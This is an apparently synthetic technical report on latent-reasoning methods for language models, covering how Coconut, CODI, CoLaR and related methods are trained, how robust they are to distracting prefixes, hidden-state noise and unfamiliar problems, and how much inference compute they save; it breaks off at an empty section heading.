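# Compressing reasoning into latent vectors: inference efficiency and robustness in language models

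## What latent reasoning is and what robustness means here

Latent reasoning is a family of methods in which a language model works through a problem using internal vectors (lists of numbers) and writes little or nothing before its answer. Most reasoning models instead write out their steps, often at great length, which takes more time and computation. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) showed that a small model could skip much of the writing by taking its own internal vectors as input, and other groups have since built variants. Since 2025, researchers have also asked whether the shortened reasoning makes answers less dependable. An irrelevant sentence in the question, a little noise inside the model or an unfamiliar kind of problem might be more likely to cause errors in such a model than in one that writes out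 its steps.

### From tokens to hidden states and back

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of entries. Each token has an embedding, a vector learned in training that is the same wherever the token occurs. The model passes the embeddings of all the tokens so far through a stack of layers, and the last layer outputs a new vector at each position, called the hidden state. Unlike the embedding, the hidden state depends on everything that came before, so the word "bank" has a different hidden state in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans.

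To find the next token, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with one row for every entry in the vocabulary. This gives each entry a score, its logit. In the notation of Hao and colleagues, slightly condensed:

$$h_t = \text{Transformer}\big(e(x_1), \dots, e(x_t)\big), \qquad p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = \text{softmax}(W h_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $e(x_t)$ is its embedding, $h_t$ is the last hidden state at that position and $W$ is the output matrix. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model then picks a token, either the most likely one or a random draw from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs again. This loop is called autoregressive generation. In *The Latent Space*, a survey of the field, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that it is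 computationally demanding because every token requires a full pass through the model and a probability calculation over the whole vocabulary.

A written chain of reasoning, or explicit chain-of-thought, uses the same loop. The model generates intermediate steps before the answer, and each token becomes an input to later passes. A single pass can do only a limited amount of sequential work because it has a fixed number of layers. Looping the output back to the input lifts that limit by adding more passes and carrying results from one to the next.

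The loop carries limited information, though. A hidden state may have two tokens nearly tied, but only the chosen token is fed back into the first layer, with no record of the near-tie. Later positions can still draw on the intermediate layers of earlier ones, so the token is not the only channel between steps.

### Feeding back a vector instead of a word

Latent reasoning leaves out the choice of a word. A written chain turns the hidden state into a token and the token into an embedding; a latent-reasoning model passes the hidden state back as the next input. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, give the form that most such models share:

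$$h_i = f_\theta(x, h_1, \dots, h_{i-1}), \qquad i = 1, \dots, N$$

$$y_j = f_\theta(x, h_1, \dots, h_N, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

The question is $x$, the latent vectors are $h_1, \dots, h_N$, the answer tokens are $y_1, y_2, \dots$, and $f_\theta$ is the model with learned parameters $\theta$. In the first line $f_\theta$ outputs a hidden state, and in the second it outputs a token. The model produces the $N$ vectors one at a time, then returns to ordinary text for the answer. $N$ is usually a constant. Hao and colleagues also trained a classifier to decide when to stop, and found that a fixed number worked about as well. Their method, Coconut, feeds the hidden state back unchanged, while a later method, CODI, first passes it through a small extra network.

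Suppose four boxes hold six pens each and someone removes five pens. To find how many are left, a written-chain model might produce "4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 5 = 19" and then the answer. Suppose that after the first equals sign it gives "24" a probability of 90% and "26" a probability of 6%, and picks "24". The next input is the embedding of "24", which would be the same if the probability had been 99% or 51%, so the embedding doesn't carry the model's uncertainty into the subtraction. If the model had picked "26", its embedding wouldn't have shown that the choice was improbable either, and the subtraction would have given 21 unless the model later corrected the error.

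In the latent version, a marker after the question starts the latent reasoning, and the model produces $h_1$. If training has gone well, $h_1$ represents the product, with a strong component for 24 and any weaker traces of 26 or anything else. The model takes this whole vector as its next input and uses it with the question to compute $h_2$, which may represent 19. A second marker ends the latent reasoning, and the model writes its answer. Two vectors have replaced eleven tokens, counting each number and sign as one.

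The latent vectors of a real model can sometimes be read almost like the steps of a written calculation. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) examined a Coconut model built on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. In one problem, someone solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. Dilgren and Wiegreffe multiplied each latent vector by the output matrix, as if to pick a word from it, and listed the ten highest-scoring tokens. The first vector's list had 3 and 10 near the top, and the second had 30 in first place. The fourth list included 5 and 8, the fifth included 40, and by the end of the latent steps the total, 70, ranked first. The second list also contained 20 and 300, alternatives that a written chain would have dropped on choosing "30". Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that finding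 a number in a vector does not prove that the model uses it.

Latent reasoning is attractive because it takes less computation. Chen and colleagues say models usually use around ten latent vectors, while written chains can run to tens of thousands of tokens. The gap is smaller on easy problems. With Llama-3.2-1B, a model of about one billion parameters, Dilgren and Wiegreffe counted 29.7 tokens per school arithmetic problem for a written chain, with 59.4% accuracy, and 13.2 for CODI, with 56.0% accuracy.

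This report examines the claim that when a few latent vectors replace a long chain of reasoning, inference takes less compute but the answer becomes easier to disrupt. Chen and colleagues conclude from their tests that there is such a tension. They began from the observation that tiny changes to continuous vectors can alter a neural network's output, whereas words can't be changed by tiny amounts. This argument is incomplete, because when an adversary rewords a question, models that reason in latent vectors and models that reason in words both receive it as tokens. The continuity of the latent vectors matters only if the disturbance reaches them and then persists or grows, which only experiments can determine.

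### Three kinds of robustness

Those experiments measure three different properties.

Input robustness means still answering correctly when someone alters the question without changing its correct answer. For example, the answer to the pen problem should still be 19 when "The library opened in 1974" is added in front of it. Chen and colleagues use both white-box and black-box tests. In white-box tests, the adversary uses the model's internals to search for the most damaging short prefix. In black-box tests, the adversary can only submit questions and see the answers. For these, Chen and colleagues used a fixed pool of irrelevant sentences containing numbers.

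Internal robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone adds noise to its hidden states without changing the question. In the pen problem, the experimenter would replace $h_1$ with $h_1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small random vector, and check whether the model still answers 19. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, ran such a test on GPT-2 with increasing Gaussian noise. The written-chain model's accuracy held steady up to a threshold and then fell sharply, while the latent-reasoning model's accuracy declined from the smallest noise onward. However, the noise went into the latent vectors of the latent-reasoning model and into the states just before the output in the written-chain model, so equal amounts of noise are not strictly comparable.

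Robustness to distribution shift is how well a model solves problems unlike those it trained on. For example, a model trained on problems with two or three steps might be given one with ten, or the pen problem in Swahili. Nothing has been added to these problems, so there is no original question to compare with, and the test instead compares accuracy on familiar problems with accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

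A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Chen and colleagues tested LVR, a model that uses latent vectors to reason about images, on V*, a benchmark of questions about images. It scored 72% both with its own vectors and with every vector set to zero, so it was fully robust to this internal change. But its score fell to 0.33% when they added noise to the image that a person would hardly notice, chosen with access to the model's internals.

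The second equation above shows how this can happen. The answer depends on $x$ as well as on the vectors, so nothing obliges the model to use the vectors at all. If it computes the answer from the question alone, noise in $h_1$ to $h_N$ changes nothing and the model looks robust. (In their theoretical analysis, Zou and colleagues write the recurrence as $h_k = f_\theta(h_{k-1})$, without the question. That makes the mathematics easier, but it leaves out this direct route from question to answer.)

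Text models show the same pattern. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested Coconut models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and replaced the latent vectors for each question with those from another question. The accuracy of Llama 3 8B went from 60.9% to 61.0%. When they swapped written chains instead, the accuracy of the same backbone fell from 62.8% to 43.4%. Zhang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the written-chain model was using its chain and the Coconut model was making little use of its vectors. That is more sensible than counting the result as clear evidence that Coconut is more robust. In separate tests with biased and unfamiliar data, they found that the Coconut models relied on shortcuts, which are surface cues that predict the answer in the training data without being a reason for it.

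The same doubt applies to part of the noise experiment. Zou and colleagues found that noise harmed latent reasoning much less on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about which categories contain which, than on arithmetic. They suggest that such puzzles tolerate small deviations in the final vector. Dilgren and Wiegreffe, who also trained GPT-2 with six Coconut vectors, offer a simpler possible explanation. On ProsQA, their latent-reasoning models almost always gave the same answer even when cut off before producing any vectors. Adding noise to the vectors would barely affect such a model's accuracy, however tolerant the task. Internal robustness is therefore a merit only if the answer depends on the vectors.

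### What a fair comparison needs

To attribute a loss of robustness to compression, we need to compare models that differ in little else. Chen and colleagues compare five latent-reasoning text models with two written-chain models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. These two are the backbones of two of the five, meaning the pretrained models they were fine-tuned from. In those two cases, the comparison controls for size and pretraining but not for fine-tuning. CODI reasons in vectors, unlike plain Llama, but it has also been trained further on a narrow range of problems. That training alone could teach a model to use every number in the text in its calculations. A misleading number would then cause more errors whether or not the model wrote out its steps.

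The remedy is a matched written-chain model, which has the same backbone and the same training problems but writes its reasoning out. Dilgren and Wiegreffe built such controls to study accuracy, and their results show how much an unmatched comparison can mislead. They trained GPT-2 on ProsQA in several ways. It scored 98.0% with Coconut and 76.0% when trained only on questions and answers, to answer at once. The Coconut model had also seen worked solutions in training, and had made more passes over the data than the written-chain control, so the 22-point difference may not have come from reasoning in vectors. To test this, they trained one model that could answer at once, after a written chain, or after latent vectors. Its accuracy on ProsQA was the same with the vectors as without any reasoning, so the 22 points most likely came from the training. An apparent gap in robustness could arise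 in the same way.

Comparisons of robustness also depend on how one reports the damage. If clean accuracy, the score on unaltered questions, is $A_0$ and accuracy under the perturbation is $A_1$, the absolute drop is $A_0 - A_1$ and retained accuracy is $A_1 / A_0$. On GSM8K, a standard set of school arithmetic problems, the five-token white-box prefixes of Chen and colleagues took Llama from 40.67% to 25.33% and DeepSeek from 77.33% to 61.44%. The drops were almost equal, at 15 and 16 points, but Llama retained 62% of its clean accuracy and DeepSeek retained 79%. The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders, because a model's absolute drop cannot exceed its clean accuracy. In the same test, CODI fell by 52 points and CoLaR, another latent-reasoning model, by only 27, but CODI retained 7% of its clean accuracy and CoLaR less than 1%.

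Retained accuracy can also mislead on tasks where guessing scores well. In Zhang and colleagues' swapping experiment, Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 25.3% when it was given another question's written chain. Its retained accuracy is still 34%, even though 25.3% is about what random choice among four options would score. Reports of retained accuracy should therefore include absolute scores and the chance level, especially for the true-or-false logic puzzles common in this literature, where guessing alone scores 50%.

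## How models are trained to replace a written chain with vectors

Training a model on written chains raises the probability of the correct next token at every position. Latent vectors have no such target, because nobody knows what the correct vector for a step like "4 × 6 = 24" would be. The methods below therefore use written solutions during training, even though the finished model writes none. They differ in how much the written steps determine what the vectors contain.

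### Coconut: deleting written steps in stages

Coconut's training schedule, called a curriculum, starts with written solutions and gradually replaces their steps with latent vectors. At stage $k$, Hao and colleagues replace the first $k$ steps of each solution with $k \times c$ latent vectors, where $c$ is the number of vectors per step. They set $c$ to 2 for arithmetic and 1 for logic puzzles.

In the pen problem with $c = 2$, the model first learns to write both equations, "4 × 6 = 24" and "24 − 5 = 19", followed by the answer. At stage 1, it computes two vectors after the question in place of the first equation, and learns to write "24 − 5 = 19" and the answer. At stage 2, it computes four vectors and writes only the answer. The arithmetic curriculum has three such stages and a final one that keeps six vectors and deletes any remaining steps, since some problems need more than three steps.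 The model spends six epochs (passes over the training data) on written solutions and three on each later stage, then stays in the final stage until epoch 50.

The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, covers only the text that is left:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(k)} = -\sum_{j} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid x, h_1, \dots, h_{kc}, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Here the $y_j$ are the tokens of the remaining steps and the answer. The loss has no terms for the question or the vectors, so the model learns to produce the vectors only through their effect on these tokens. If the model gives a low probability to "24 − 5 = 19", the gradient passes back through the vectors, and gradient descent adjusts the parameters that produced them. Because each vector depends on the one before, a stage with $n$ vectors takes $n + 1$ passes through the model, one for each vector and one for the text.

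This objective rewards the vectors for helping to predict the text that follows, not for preserving the deleted text. Hao and colleagues point this out and regard it as an advantage, since the model may find a better representation of a step than words provide. At stage 1 of the pen problem, the vectors reduce the loss if they make 24 easy to obtain, because the next equation starts with it. The loss is the same whether or not anyone could recover the 4 and the 6 from the vectors. By stage 2 only the answer is left, so a model that reached 19 without computing 24 would score just as well.

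The curriculum is essential to Coconut. When Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the final stage alone, it scored 14.4% on GSM8K, compared with 34.1% with the full curriculum. Its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 76.1% on ProsQA. On ProntoQA, a simpler set of logic puzzles, it fell from 99.8% to 52.4%, which is little better than guessing. Without the curriculum, the vectors brought no benefit, since models trained to answer immediately, without vectors or written solutions, scored 16.5% on GSM8K, 76.7% on ProsQA and 93.8% on ProntoQA. A model trained with the curriculum but without the vectors scored 95.5% on ProsQA but only 21.6% on GSM8K, so the vectors helped substantially with arithmetic but made very little difference to the puzzles.

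Zou and colleagues offer a proof that latent reasoning needs a curriculum. They compare the vectors a model generates early in training with those an ideal model would generate, and show that a model trained on the self-generated vectors can never match the ideal one. But the theorem assumes that the self-generated vectors lead to correct answers less often than the ideal ones by a fixed gap, and whether training could close that gap is the point in dispute. The experiments support the more modest conclusion, drawn by Hao and colleagues, that the model needs guidance from written solutions. Other methods provide that guidance without a staged curriculum.

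Later training stages also appear to overwrite what the model learned in earlier ones. When Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, gave a finished Coconut model fewer vectors than usual, it often went straight to the answer instead of writing out the remaining steps as it had learned to do in earlier stages. They therefore mixed earlier material into each stage, with stage $i$ receiving a share proportional to $i + 1$. At stage 3, for example, 40% of the data comes from the current stage and 10% consists of full written solutions. GPT-2's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 34.09% to 41.06%, compared with 43.56% for their written-chain model. Most of the accuracy gap between the two kinds of model thus came from this particular training schedule, and a difference in robustness between them could have the same origin.

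### CODI: matching a teacher's hidden state

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, also attributed Coconut's lower accuracy to forgetting, and they replaced the stages with self-distillation. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model, and in self-distillation the same network is both student and teacher.

CODI trains one model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives the question and the written solution and learns to predict the solution's tokens. The student receives only the question, produces six latent vectors and learns to predict the answer. *RuPLaR* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains CODI's small extra network as a repair to Coconut, which feeds the model hidden states in place of embeddings, although the two kinds of vector are not interchangeable.

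Training reduces a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L = \alpha L_T + \beta L_S + \gamma L_A, \qquad L_A = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{l=1}^{M} \lVert \text{sg}[t_l] - s_l \rVert_1$$

Here $L_T$ and $L_S$ are the ordinary prediction losses for the teacher and the student. The alignment loss, $L_A$, compares their hidden states at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:". At layer $l$ the teacher's state is $t_l$ and the student's is $s_l$. The loss sums the absolute differences between the two states at each layer, then averages those sums over the network's $M$ layers. The teacher has processed the written steps by the time it reaches the colon, so its hidden state there reflects them, and the student has to reach a similar state through its vectors. The stop-gradient operator, sg, keeps the teacher's state fixed as a target, so this loss moves the student towards the teacher.

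Shen and colleagues leave the last step out of the written solutions. In the pen problem, the teacher would receive "4 × 6 = 24" but not "24 − 5 = 19". If it received the second equation, it could copy 19 from there, and the teacher's state at the colon would contain little of the reasoning that the student is supposed to learn.

With GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7% on GSM8K, well above Coconut and close to the 44.1% scored by a written-chain model. With Llama-3.2-1B, it scored 55.6%, compared with 61.6% for the written-chain model. These results show that training doesn't always need stages. But CODI, like Coconut, sets no target for the latent vectors. Its alignment loss applies only at a later position, which also has direct access to the question. A student could therefore match part of the teacher's state without using the latent vectors.

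### CoLaR, PCCoT and Render-of-Thought

CoLaR gives each vector a target built from the written text. At each training step, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think Silently, Think Fast*, choose a compression factor $c$ at random, divide the written solution into groups of $c$ tokens, and add up the embeddings in each group. With $c = 5$, the eleven tokens of the pen solution become three vectors. They divide each sum by $\sqrt{c}$ to keep the variance of unrelated embeddings at its usual size. Dividing by $c$ would shrink the variance to $1/c$ of that size and give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. A small additional network learns to predict the mean and spread of the next merged vector, and the model draws its next input at random from that distribution, so the same question can lead to different vectors on different runs. A second training phase uses this variety for reinforcement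 learning, rewarding runs that end in a correct answer and giving short ones more reward per step. The targets stay close to the text but lose the order of tokens within a group, so "24 − 5" and "5 − 24" produce the same merged vector if their tokens fall in one group, and the model has to infer from the context which one it is.

In Coconut and CODI, the model computes the vectors one at a time because each depends on the one before it. *Parallel Continuous Chain-of-Thought with Jacobi Iteration* (Wu, Teng and Tu, 2025) introduces PCCoT, which updates all the vectors at once using a technique for solving systems of equations. Every vector starts with a provisional value, and each round recalculates them all from the values of the previous round. The first vector depends only on the question, so it is final after one round, and the second is final after two. Running as many rounds as there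 are vectors would give the sequential result, and stopping sooner gives an approximation in less time. The designer chooses the number of vectors and the number of extra rounds separately. On GPT-2, Wu and colleagues report higher accuracy than sequential latent reasoning in about half the time, along with better "stability and robustness", with results averaged over three training runs.

*Render-of-Thought* (RoT; Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes its training targets from images of written solutions. It starts with a model that can process images as well as words. Each solution is rendered as a single line of black text on a white background, and the model's vision encoder converts the image into a sequence of vectors. In the first stage of training, a small added network learns to convert the language model's hidden states into those vectors, while the language model stays fixed. In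 the second stage, the added network stays fixed and the language model learns to produce correct answers, with no further penalty for departing from the image vectors. The finished model generates 32 vectors per problem and no images. With a four-billion-parameter backbone, it averaged 55.4% on four sets of arithmetic problems, compared with 79.3% for a written chain and 47.8% for answering directly. Without the first stage, the average fell to 42.2%, below that of the model that answered directly, a pattern also seen in Coconut without its curriculum.

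Results for the same method can differ greatly between research groups. Wang and colleagues also trained CODI and Coconut on a four-billion-parameter backbone, where CODI scored 7.28% on GSM8K and Coconut scored 16.9%. CODI's designers had reached 55.6% with a much smaller model. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues trained every model for three epochs, while the original Coconut recipe trains for six on written solutions alone. When a robustness study retrains several methods for the same amount of time, a method that looks fragile may just need longer training.

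### What the vectors have reason to keep

Coconut's loss does not require the vectors to preserve the deleted steps, and Zou and colleagues argue that Coconut's training pushes the vectors to discard part of those steps. Their argument is based on the information bottleneck, a theory of how to compress data while keeping what is useful for a given purpose.

Call the deleted steps $S_{\text{past}}$ and the remaining ones $S_{\text{future}}$. The argument uses conditional mutual information, $I(A; B \mid X)$, which measures how much learning $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$ for someone who already knows $X$. Zou and colleagues first show that, for a sufficiently flexible model, reducing Coconut's loss at stage $k$ amounts to increasing $I(h_k; S_{\text{future}} \mid X)$, where $h_k$ is the latent vector and $X$ the question. They then assume that the vector can hold only a limited amount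 of information, $R$, about the deleted steps. Combining the goal with the limit gives

$$\min \; I(h_k; S_{\text{past}} \mid X) - \beta \, I(h_k; S_{\text{future}} \mid X)$$

The first term penalizes any information the vector retains about the deleted steps. The second rewards information that helps predict the rest of the chain, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this reward relative to the penalty. The ideal vector keeps only what helps predict the rest of the chain. In the pen problem, after the first step, it would keep 24 but lose the fact that 24 came from 4 and 6.

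The penalty for retaining information comes from the assumed limit, however, not from Coconut's loss. If the vector has spare capacity, the limit has no effect and the first term vanishes. GPT-2's hidden states have 768 components, which may be ample for a few short equations. Zou and colleagues also estimate that $\beta$ grows in proportion to $k/(M-k)$, where $M$ is the number of steps. The last stage, which produces the finished model, has $k = M$, so this ratio becomes infinite there.

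A more basic difficulty is that a Coconut model computes its vectors from the question alone, since the deleted steps are no longer in its input. Given the question, the vectors contain no new information about the steps, so both terms in the formula are zero. The vectors help by making 24 available to the next pass without further calculation, even though the question already determined it. The bottleneck is therefore more convincing as an analogy for what a network of limited size can easily use than as the exact equivalence that Zou and colleagues claim.

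Even as an analogy, it suggests how compression could reduce robustness. The explanation here is an inference that their experiments did not test. Training rewards the vectors for carrying whatever the rest of the chain usually needs, so a rarely needed detail may be missing when an unusual question makes it matter. Suppose someone removes five pencils, not pens, from the boxes. A solution in full sentences would mention "24 pens", so the word "pens" would be available when the model came to subtract. If the objects had matched in every training problem, a vector would need only the number 24, and the model might wrongly subtract 5.

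Two facts weaken this prediction. The question is still part of the input, so the model can look back at the word "pens". The written chains in many of these experiments would also lack the word, because the popular training set GSM8K-Aug reduces its solutions to bare equations, so a loss of this kind should appear mainly in comparisons with chains in ordinary language. Compression could also make errors less likely, since a vector that kept only what the calculation needs would leave out irrelevant details such as "The library opened in 1974". But a model learns to ignore stray numbers only if its training problems contain some. The bottleneck argument alone doesn't establish whether compression makes a model more or less robust, because some unusual questions add a detail that the model should ignore and others add one that it must notice.

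### Giving the vectors targets of their own

If vectors drop details or go unused because nothing specifies their content, closer supervision might help. Luo and colleagues supervise them directly by turning each written step into a probability distribution over its tokens and training a vector to match it. For "4 × 6 = 24", one version of their rule might give a weight of 0.2 each to 4, × and 6, and 0.4 to the result, 24. All other tokens get zero, so even this supervision preserves the calculation but not the wording.

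Cui and colleagues tested the effects of such supervision. They class Coconut and CODI as weakly supervised, because training shapes their vectors only through later text or a later hidden state. They class CoLaR and SIM-CoT as strongly supervised. SIM-CoT adds a loss to CODI for reconstructing each written step from its vector. When they removed the vectors, CODI, on a Llama backbone, still solved about 30% of the GSM8K problems, while CoLaR solved almost none. On ProsQA, every method except CoLaR did about as well without vectors as with them.

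A second test added random noise to the vectors just before the model answered. The noise was roughly a hundred times as large as the vectors. For the written-chain models, the test added the noise to the last token before the answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the noise was added.

| Method | Supervision | GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K, GPT-2 | ProsQA, Llama-3.2-1B | ProsQA, GPT-2 |
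|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | weak | 37.0 → 20.6 | 34.1 → 3.8 | 99.4 → 99.4 | 97.8 → 89.0 |
| CODI | weak | 55.6 → 27.5 | 43.6 → 8.9 | 100 → 99.6 | 80.8 → 80.8 |
| CoLaR | strong | 25.2 → 3.3 | 18.4 → 2.8 | 98.2 → 60.9 | 77.5 → 46.8 |
| SIM-CoT | strong | 56.0 → 10.1 | 42.2 → 7.1 | 100 → 97.6 | 80.6 → 75.6 |
| Written chain | every token | 61.7 → 0.0 | 43.6 → 0.1 | 90.6 → 0.4 | 81.0 → 0.0 |

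Cui and colleagues conclude that weak supervision encourages shortcuts from question to answer and strong supervision reduces them. The Llama results on arithmetic fit this well. After noise had destroyed their vectors, Coconut and CODI retained about half of their accuracy, while the strongly supervised methods retained less than a fifth. With GPT-2 the difference disappears, and Coconut retained the least of the four. On ProsQA, SIM-CoT barely used its vectors despite its strong supervision, so a target for each vector doesn't guarantee that the answer will depend on it. The written-chain results are hard to compare with the rest because the noise seems to have stopped the model from producing a valid answer at all. It scored 0.4% on ProsQA, where each question has two possible answers and a model that had only lost its reasoning should still get about half of them right.

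According to Cui and colleagues, strong supervision leaves the vectors less freedom to represent several possible solutions at once. They drew 100 answers per problem from each GPT-2 model and counted the distinct ones. The improved Coconut averaged 15.8 and CoLaR only 3.2, but these two methods differ in much more than supervision. CODI and SIM-CoT are a closer comparison, because SIM-CoT is CODI with an added training loss. SIM-CoT gave slightly more distinct answers than CODI on both backbones (13.6 against 13.0 with GPT-2, and 7.5 against 6.4 with Llama), so the added supervision did not reduce diversity there.

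Cui and colleagues also got Coconut to use its vectors on ProsQA by changing its training in two ways. In the early stages, they computed the loss only on the next written step, so that the model could not learn to jump from the question to the final answer. They also mixed in data from earlier stages again. With either change alone, accuracy stayed above 93% when noise was added to the vectors. With both, the model scored 93.6% on clean vectors and 4.4% on noisy ones. This drop shows that the model was using its vectors, since the ordinary Coconut model had withstood the noise only because it hardly used them.

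## What the compression saves

Compression reduces the waiting time, memory and arithmetic needed to produce an answer, but by very different factors.

### Passes, cache and attention

A language model can read a whole question in one pass, because every token is available at the start and the hardware can process them side by side. It can't do this with tokens it has yet to write, since each depends on the one before. Waiting time therefore grows with the number of sequential passes. If the model takes $R$ reasoning steps and then writes $A$ answer tokens, the time is roughly

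$$T \approx t_{\text{read}} + (R + A - 1)\, t_{\text{pass}}$$

where $t_{\text{read}}$ is the time for the pass over the question, which also produces the first step, and $t_{\text{pass}}$ is the time for each later pass.

Generating a latent vector takes one forward pass through the model, as generating a written token does. Hao and colleagues timed GPT-2 solving one GSM8K problem at a time on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics chip. The model took 0.03 seconds to answer directly, 0.09 seconds with Coconut's six vectors and 0.26 seconds with a written chain. Dividing the extra time by the extra steps gives about 10 milliseconds per step for both vectors and words, so Coconut was faster than the written chain only because it took fewer steps. In principle, a latent step can take slightly less compute because the model doesn't have to score the vocabulary.

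Memory grows with the number of positions. At each layer, the model stores a key and a value for every position, which are vectors that later positions use to look up earlier ones. This store is the key-value cache, and its size in bytes is

$$2 \times L \times H \times d \times b \times n$$

for $L$ layers, $H$ key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values), $d$ numbers per head, $b$ bytes per number and $n$ positions. The configuration of Llama-3.2-1B on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists 16 layers and eight key-value heads with 64 numbers each. At two bytes per number, each position takes up 32,768 bytes.

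Attention, the operation that looks up earlier positions, adds work that grows with the square of the chain's length. Each new position compares itself with all positions so far, so after a question of $q$ tokens, $R$ reasoning steps require

$$\sum_{i=1}^{R} (q+i) = qR + \frac{R(R+1)}{2}$$

comparisons in each attention head at each layer.

Suppose Llama-3.2-1B receives a 100-token question and gives a five-token answer. The table compares a written chain of 1,000 tokens with six latent vectors, not counting the two markers around the vectors. The last row uses the usual approximation of two operations per parameter for each position and omits attention.

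| | 1,000 written tokens | 6 latent vectors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential passes, including the answer | 1,005 | 11 | 91 |
| Cache for the reasoning alone | 32.8 MB | 0.2 MB | 167 |
| Cache for question, reasoning and answer | 36.2 MB | 3.6 MB | 10 |
| Attention comparisons per head and layer, reasoning only | 600,500 | 621 | 967 |
| Operations on the model's parameters | 2.7 trillion | 0.27 trillion | 10 |

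The total cache shrinks only tenfold because the question and answer still need their positions, and the same is true of the arithmetic. Attention shrinks by the largest ratio, but this matters little at this length because the written chain's comparisons, across all heads and layers, take about 79 billion operations, or 3% of the work on the parameters. The chain would have to reach nearly 38,000 tokens before the comparisons took as many operations as the parameters.

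Cache size matters most to an operator who serves many users at once. A server with 10 GB of free memory could hold the caches for about 280 written-chain problems at full length, or about 2,750 latent ones. An operator could also use the saving to run each question several times and take the most common answer.

### Measured savings and their price in accuracy

Real savings have been smaller than in this example because most experiments use problems with short solutions. On GSM8K, Coconut reduced the average output from 25.0 tokens to 8.2, counting each latent vector as a token, but accuracy fell from 42.9% to 34.1%. On the ProntoQA logic puzzles, it reduced the output from 92.5 tokens to 9.0, and accuracy rose from 98.8% to 99.8%.

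The vectors contributed little to the ProntoQA result. When Hao and colleagues ran the same curriculum without any vectors, GPT-2 scored 99.9% with an output of only 3.0 tokens. On GSM8K, the vectors improved accuracy enough to justify the time they add. Hao and colleagues tried replacing them with pause tokens, which are fixed tokens without content that give the model extra computation but carry no result from one step to the next. Pause tokens add almost no waiting time because the model can process them together with the question, but accuracy was 24.1%, ten points below Coconut's.

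CODI's accuracy was closer to that of a written chain. Shen and colleagues counted eight positions for its reasoning (six vectors and two markers), compared with about 25 tokens for the written chain. With GPT-2, the average time per problem fell from 0.17 to 0.062 seconds, a 2.7-fold speed-up, and accuracy fell by 0.4 points. With Llama-3.2-1B, the time fell from 0.73 to 0.27 seconds, also a 2.7-fold speed-up, but accuracy fell by 6 points. The time needed to read the question and write the answer limits these gains. GPT-2 took 0.035 seconds to answer without reasoning, so even if the vectors had taken no time, it would have been only 4.9 times as fast as with the written chain.

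*OneLatent* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest compression ratios, 87.4 and 80.6 times on two sets of logic puzzles. It compresses the whole chain of reasoning into a single vector. As in Render-of-Thought, the training target comes from an image of the written solution, but in *OneLatent* a vision encoder and a language model turn that image into one vector.

These ratios depend on chains that Lv and colleagues had lengthened. They had a language model add intermediate steps to the ProntoQA and ProsQA solutions until each reached a target length, and used a language model to check each addition. The lengthened chains averaged 785 tokens on ProntoQA and 805 on ProsQA. On the original puzzles, the written chains averaged 121 and 33 tokens, and OneLatent's output was 12 and 4 times shorter. OneLatent's output was nine or ten tokens in both versions, mostly the answer itself.

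The effect of the 80-fold compression on accuracy is unclear. OneLatent scored 99.9% and 98.1% on the lengthened sets, and Lv and colleagues compare this with written-chain scores of 99.8% and 97.8%. But those written-chain scores may be the wrong baseline, because they exactly match OneLatent's own scores on the original puzzles, including the margins of error. The written chain scored 94.5% and 76.2% on the original puzzles.

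OneLatent is less accurate than the written chain on arithmetic. It scored 24.8% on GSM8K, compared with 40.5% for the written chain, and 36.5% on SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, compared with 52.0%. Lv and colleagues' main figure, an average loss of 2.21 points over five test sets, combines these losses with gains on the logic puzzles.

| Method and test | Written chain: length | Written chain: accuracy | Latent: length | Latent: accuracy |
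|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2, GSM8K | 25.0 | 42.9% | 8.2 | 34.1% |
| Coconut, GPT-2, ProntoQA | 92.5 | 98.8% | 9.0 | 99.8% |
| CODI, GPT-2, GSM8K | 25.1 | 44.1% | 8 | 43.7% |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 25.4 | 61.6% | 8 | 55.6% |
| OneLatent, GSM8K | 31.0 | 40.5% | 5.1 | 24.8% |
| OneLatent, ProntoQA | 121 | 94.5% | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The lengths for Coconut and OneLatent include the answer, while those for CODI cover only the reasoning.

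Output token counts can also understate how much computation a method needs. *Thinking in Latents* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) places a few adjustable vectors before the question and runs the model repeatedly to refine them until they stop changing. On GSM8K with Llama-3.2-1B, this cut the output from 25.4 tokens to 2.5, but accuracy fell from 23.2% to 17.2%. The model made 3.5 refinement passes on average. Because the vectors come before the question, each change to them alters the question's hidden states, so the model has to process the whole question again. For a 100-token question, it processes about 450 positions in total, compared with 125 when it writes out the chain. The hardware therefore does more than three times as much work, even though the user waits for fewer passes.

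### Long chains and short ones

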